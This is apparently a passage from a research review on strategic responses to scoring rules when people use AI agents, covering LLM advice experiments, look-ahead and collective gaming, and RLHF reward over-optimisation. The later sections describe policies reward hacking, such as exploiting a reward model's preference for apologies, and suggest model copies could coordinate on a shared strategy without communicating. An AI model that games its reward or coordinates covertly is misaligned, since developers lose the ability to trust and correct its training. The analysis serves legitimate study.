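Many applicants may rely on the same few models, which could make their responses more uniform. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how language models respond to scoring rules. Xie and colleagues simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort among the features they could change. The prompts included the person's profile and the aim, but not the rule. They compared the models' advice with the textbook best response under quadratic costs, which assumes people know the rule. The table gives the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

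| Setting | Textbook response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The models sometimes beat the textbook response because they recommended more effort than the gain was worth. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model is a reasonable stand-in for people who follow AI advice. That seems fair in four settings, but loan approval is a clear exception. The best response to that rule was to put most of one's effort into taking out more real-estate loans, which would be hard to guess without seeing the weights. GPT-5 ignored that feature and recommended reducing debt, using less of the available credit and earning more.

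That advice did more to make applicants good borrowers than to get them the loan. When a neural network stood in for the true chance of repayment, GPT-5's advice raised that chance by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the textbook response. Neither made much difference when judged by the lender's own rule. A secret rule with odd weights may therefore steer AI-advised applicants towards improvement, at least until their agents can test the rule. Xie and colleagues asked for advice only once and gave no feedback on the result. The newest model they used dates from August 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

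The models varied their advice with the person's profile and spread the effort over more features than the textbook response, which was the same for everybody because the rules were linear. The results therefore don't support a simple claim that copies all respond alike. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same average advice on public assistance, differing by at most 0.013 on any feature. Two people with similar records who ask the same model will probably get similar answers.

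Gaming by everyone does the scorer no harm if it raises each applicant's feature by the same amount. Suppose a feature equals the outcome and has a variance of 1 without gaming, and a share p of applicants use an agent that adds 2 to it. The scorer can correct for the average shift but can't tell who used an agent, so the best-fitting weight on the feature is 1/(1 + 4p(1 − p)). That is 0.64 if 17% use the agent, falls to its minimum of 0.5 if half do, and returns to 1 if everyone does. If the agent instead replaces what people would have written with text of the same quality for all, universal use makes the feature useless for telling applicants apart. Cover letters lie between these cases, since weak writers gained more than strong ones on Freelancer.com.

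Shared models could also cause many scored parties to change their behaviour at once, which would remove the stability that comes from people responding at different times. If most applicants use the same agent and its developer releases a new version, they may all change their behaviour on the same day.

### Agents that look ahead

An agent that can train models could also predict how the scorer will retrain. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies what happens if scored parties do this. A level-1 applicant responds to the current rule, as in ordinary strategic classification. A level-2 applicant assumes that everyone else is at level 1, predicts the rule the scorer will fit to their data, and responds to that rule. For instance, a level-2 job applicant might drop a popular keyword, expecting it to lose its value once every résumé contains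 it. A level-3 applicant assumes that everyone else is at level 2, and so on.

Zhu and colleagues proved that when ρ is below 1, each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most

α₁ρ + α₂ρ² + α₃ρ³ + …

where αₖ is the share of applicants at level k. With ρ = 0.5, at most half the distance remains after each round if everyone is at level 1, and at most a quarter if everyone is at level 2. Retraining settles faster, but it settles on the same rule, and nobody ends up better off than they would have been at level 1. At the stable point, the next rule is the same as the current one, so an applicant who predicts it perfectly learns nothing new. In the credit simulator with ε = 0.5, mixtures of level-1 and level-2 applicants converged faster the more level-2 applicants there were.

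The theorem doesn't cover ρ ≥ 1, where deeper reasoning can do harm. In the credit-line example, the best-fitting weight for a level-1 population is 1 − bθ. Level-2 applicants expect that weight and respond to it, so the best-fitting weight becomes 1 − b(1 − bθ). The table shows the factor by which each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point.

| Population | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
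| All at level 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| All at level 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Half at each level | −0.125 | 0.375 |

At b = 1.5, retraining diverges faster if everyone looks ahead but settles if half do, because the two groups push the weight in opposite directions. When everyone is at level 2, the minus sign disappears, so the weight drifts steadily in one direction. A lender that checked its past weights could then mistake gaming for self-fulfilling feedback.

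### Acting as a group

Looking ahead brings an individual no lasting benefit because one applicant can't change what the scorer learns, but a group can. In Zhu and colleagues' model, the whole population chooses a joint strategy, knowing that the scorer will fit its next rule to the resulting data. This puts the population in the leader's position from the discussion of who moves first. Zhu and colleagues call the population's gain over everyone acting alone the benefit of coordination.

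The benefit of coordinating is zero if the two sides want exactly the same thing, because what is best for each person is then also best for the group. It is also zero if their interests are exactly opposed, because the group loses as much by distorting its data as it gains by influencing the rule. Between these extremes, it can be arbitrarily large. For example, a platform might learn from workers' reports how long a job takes and pay them according to its prediction. If the job takes two hours, one worker who reports three gains nothing, because the prediction hardly changes. If everyone reports three, the platform predicts three and pays for three hours. The workers want high predictions, and they can get them because the platform tries to predict their reports accurately.

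In practice only some people join such an effort. Hardt and co-authors proposed a model for this in 2023 under the name algorithmic collective action, and Zhu and colleagues build on it. A share α of the population follows a common strategy h, and the rest behave as usual:

data = α × (data under strategy h) + (1 − α) × (ordinary data)

Suppose the workers want a prediction of three hours, because customers would leave if it were higher. If half of them take part, they have to report four hours to bring the average to three. If the group then grows to 80% of the workers and still reports four, the prediction rises to 3.6. Zhu and colleagues found the same overshoot in the credit simulator. Members gained more from a fixed strategy as the group grew to the size the strategy was designed for, and less after that. When the group's interests were exactly opposed to the lender's, members did best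 in a very small group, because the lender's response to a large one undid their gains.

Collectives can also make retraining more stable. A group that follows a fixed strategy doesn't react to the rule, so it lowers ρ just as other unresponsive data do. If no one else reacts either, retraining settles after one round, though on a rule the group has shaped.

None of these experiments involved AI agents. The results matter for agents because agents may be able to coordinate more easily than thousands of strangers can. A company that runs agents for many applicants could give them all one strategy, and copies of a model might choose the same strategy without communicating, since each could expect the others to reason as it does. The Freelancer.com tool gave many workers similar letters, but it improved every letter as much as possible, and the callback gains faded within months. A coordinated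 group might have improved its letters less to keep them informative, like the scored parties in the regression example who gained by gaming less.

### When the scored party is a model in training

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the scoring rule, the policy is the scored party, and the developers are the scorer.

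Early studies kept the reward model fixed. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against reward models of various sizes and used a separate reference reward model to represent true preferences. They measured over-optimisation as the gap between the two scores as the policy moved away from its starting point (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). They found that optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance under the reference model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The same happened with the simplest form of search by trial, in which they trained no policy and chose the highest-scoring of many sampled answers.

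A fixed reward model is a scorer that is never retrained, and the policy may go through thousands of training updates to raise its score. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which plays the same role as the money or effort a person must spend to game a score. If the penalty is c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of answers have changed, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/c) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

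*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed. Suppose that 1% of the original answers contain an apology and that an apology adds 2 to the reward. With the penalty at c = 1, the best policy apologises in 7% of answers. This rises to 36% at c = 0.5 and 99.6% at c = 0.2. A smaller penalty makes the policy more sensitive to each error in the reward model, just as a larger ε makes applicants more sensitive to each weight.

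With that formula, a given reward model always leads to the same policy, so there is a distribution map and the retraining theorems could in principle apply. But real training departs from the theorems' assumptions. Developers usually stop before the policy reaches its best response and continue from the current policy after revising the reward model, so the data depend on earlier reward models as well as the current one. Reward models are also neural networks, whose loss lacks the curvature in the weights that the basic theorem requires. Finally, the people who compare answers can be fooled, so the outcome itself can be gamed.

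Recent methods update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to the reward model being trained on the original model's answers but used to score those of a different model. The method gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers have become more likely under the current policy. If an answer has become three times as likely, it counts three times as much. Developers refit the reward model with these weights, train the policy further, and repeat. Without new human judgments, this reached a higher final reward in the experiments than standard training, which stalled early. The paper also shows that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

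*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lets the reward model adapt to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy produces while processing an answer. The hidden states for the same question and answer differed considerably between training stages, so they contain information about how the policy has changed. This adaptation is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a fixed pattern such as the apologies.

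Both methods let the scorer update without waiting for new outcomes, but they can't fill gaps in the evidence. If the original comparisons never included a certain trick, reweighting them won't show what people think of it.

These studies also leave the effect of relative speed largely open. The off-policy paper compares a fixed reward model with one that developers correct in stages. The comparison shows that updating helps, but not how often developers need to do it. Xie and colleagues tested single responses to fixed rules, and Zhu and colleagues let applicants finish responding before every refit. A direct test would give agents the same total number of attempts against a retrained scorer and vary only how many they make between updates. Reward models would suit this test well because developers can count the policy's steps exactly.

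### What the scorer can do with AI

Developers who train a policy can also control how fast the scored party adapts, which no lender can do. They can pause training, restart it from an earlier version or revise the reward model after every hundred steps. Other scorers can control only their own pace. Zrnic and colleagues argue that large platforms can react to changes in behaviour almost instantly because they have far more computing power and data than the people they score. A scorer's new rule also applies to every applicant at once, whereas an exploit has to spread from one applicant to the next, unless they all use the same agent.

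Cheaper AI helps the scorer too. Galdin and Silbert had a language model read about 1.6 million proposals, more than most employers could have paid people to read. In a test on a small subset, its grades agreed with a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades agreed with each other. Better reading would not have restored the old signal, however, because the model measured tailoring well both before and after ChatGPT, but afterward employers could no longer learn anything about a worker from tailoring.

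AI also doesn't make true outcomes arrive sooner, and this may be the scorer's main disadvantage. The bound on how far a scorer lags behind a moving target grows with the speed of drift multiplied by the sum of the update interval and the wait for outcomes. Suppose a lender updates every 30 days and waits 60 days to see early repayments. If AI makes exploits appear ten times as fast and the lender updates ten times as often, every 3 days, the wait is still 60 days, so the bound becomes seven times as large. More applications don't help if they bring no more outcomes. On Freelancer.com, applications per job doubled, but each job still produced at most one hire whose work an employer could rate.

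A scorer can respond by relying on features that AI can't easily change, as employers did when they turned to past reviews, or by adding requirements that AI can't make easier to meet. A refundable deposit or an identity check for each application would limit ε, as the second and third rows of the first table show, and would also limit the number of attempts. But honest applicants would also have to pay the deposit and pass the check, which is the social burden described earlier.
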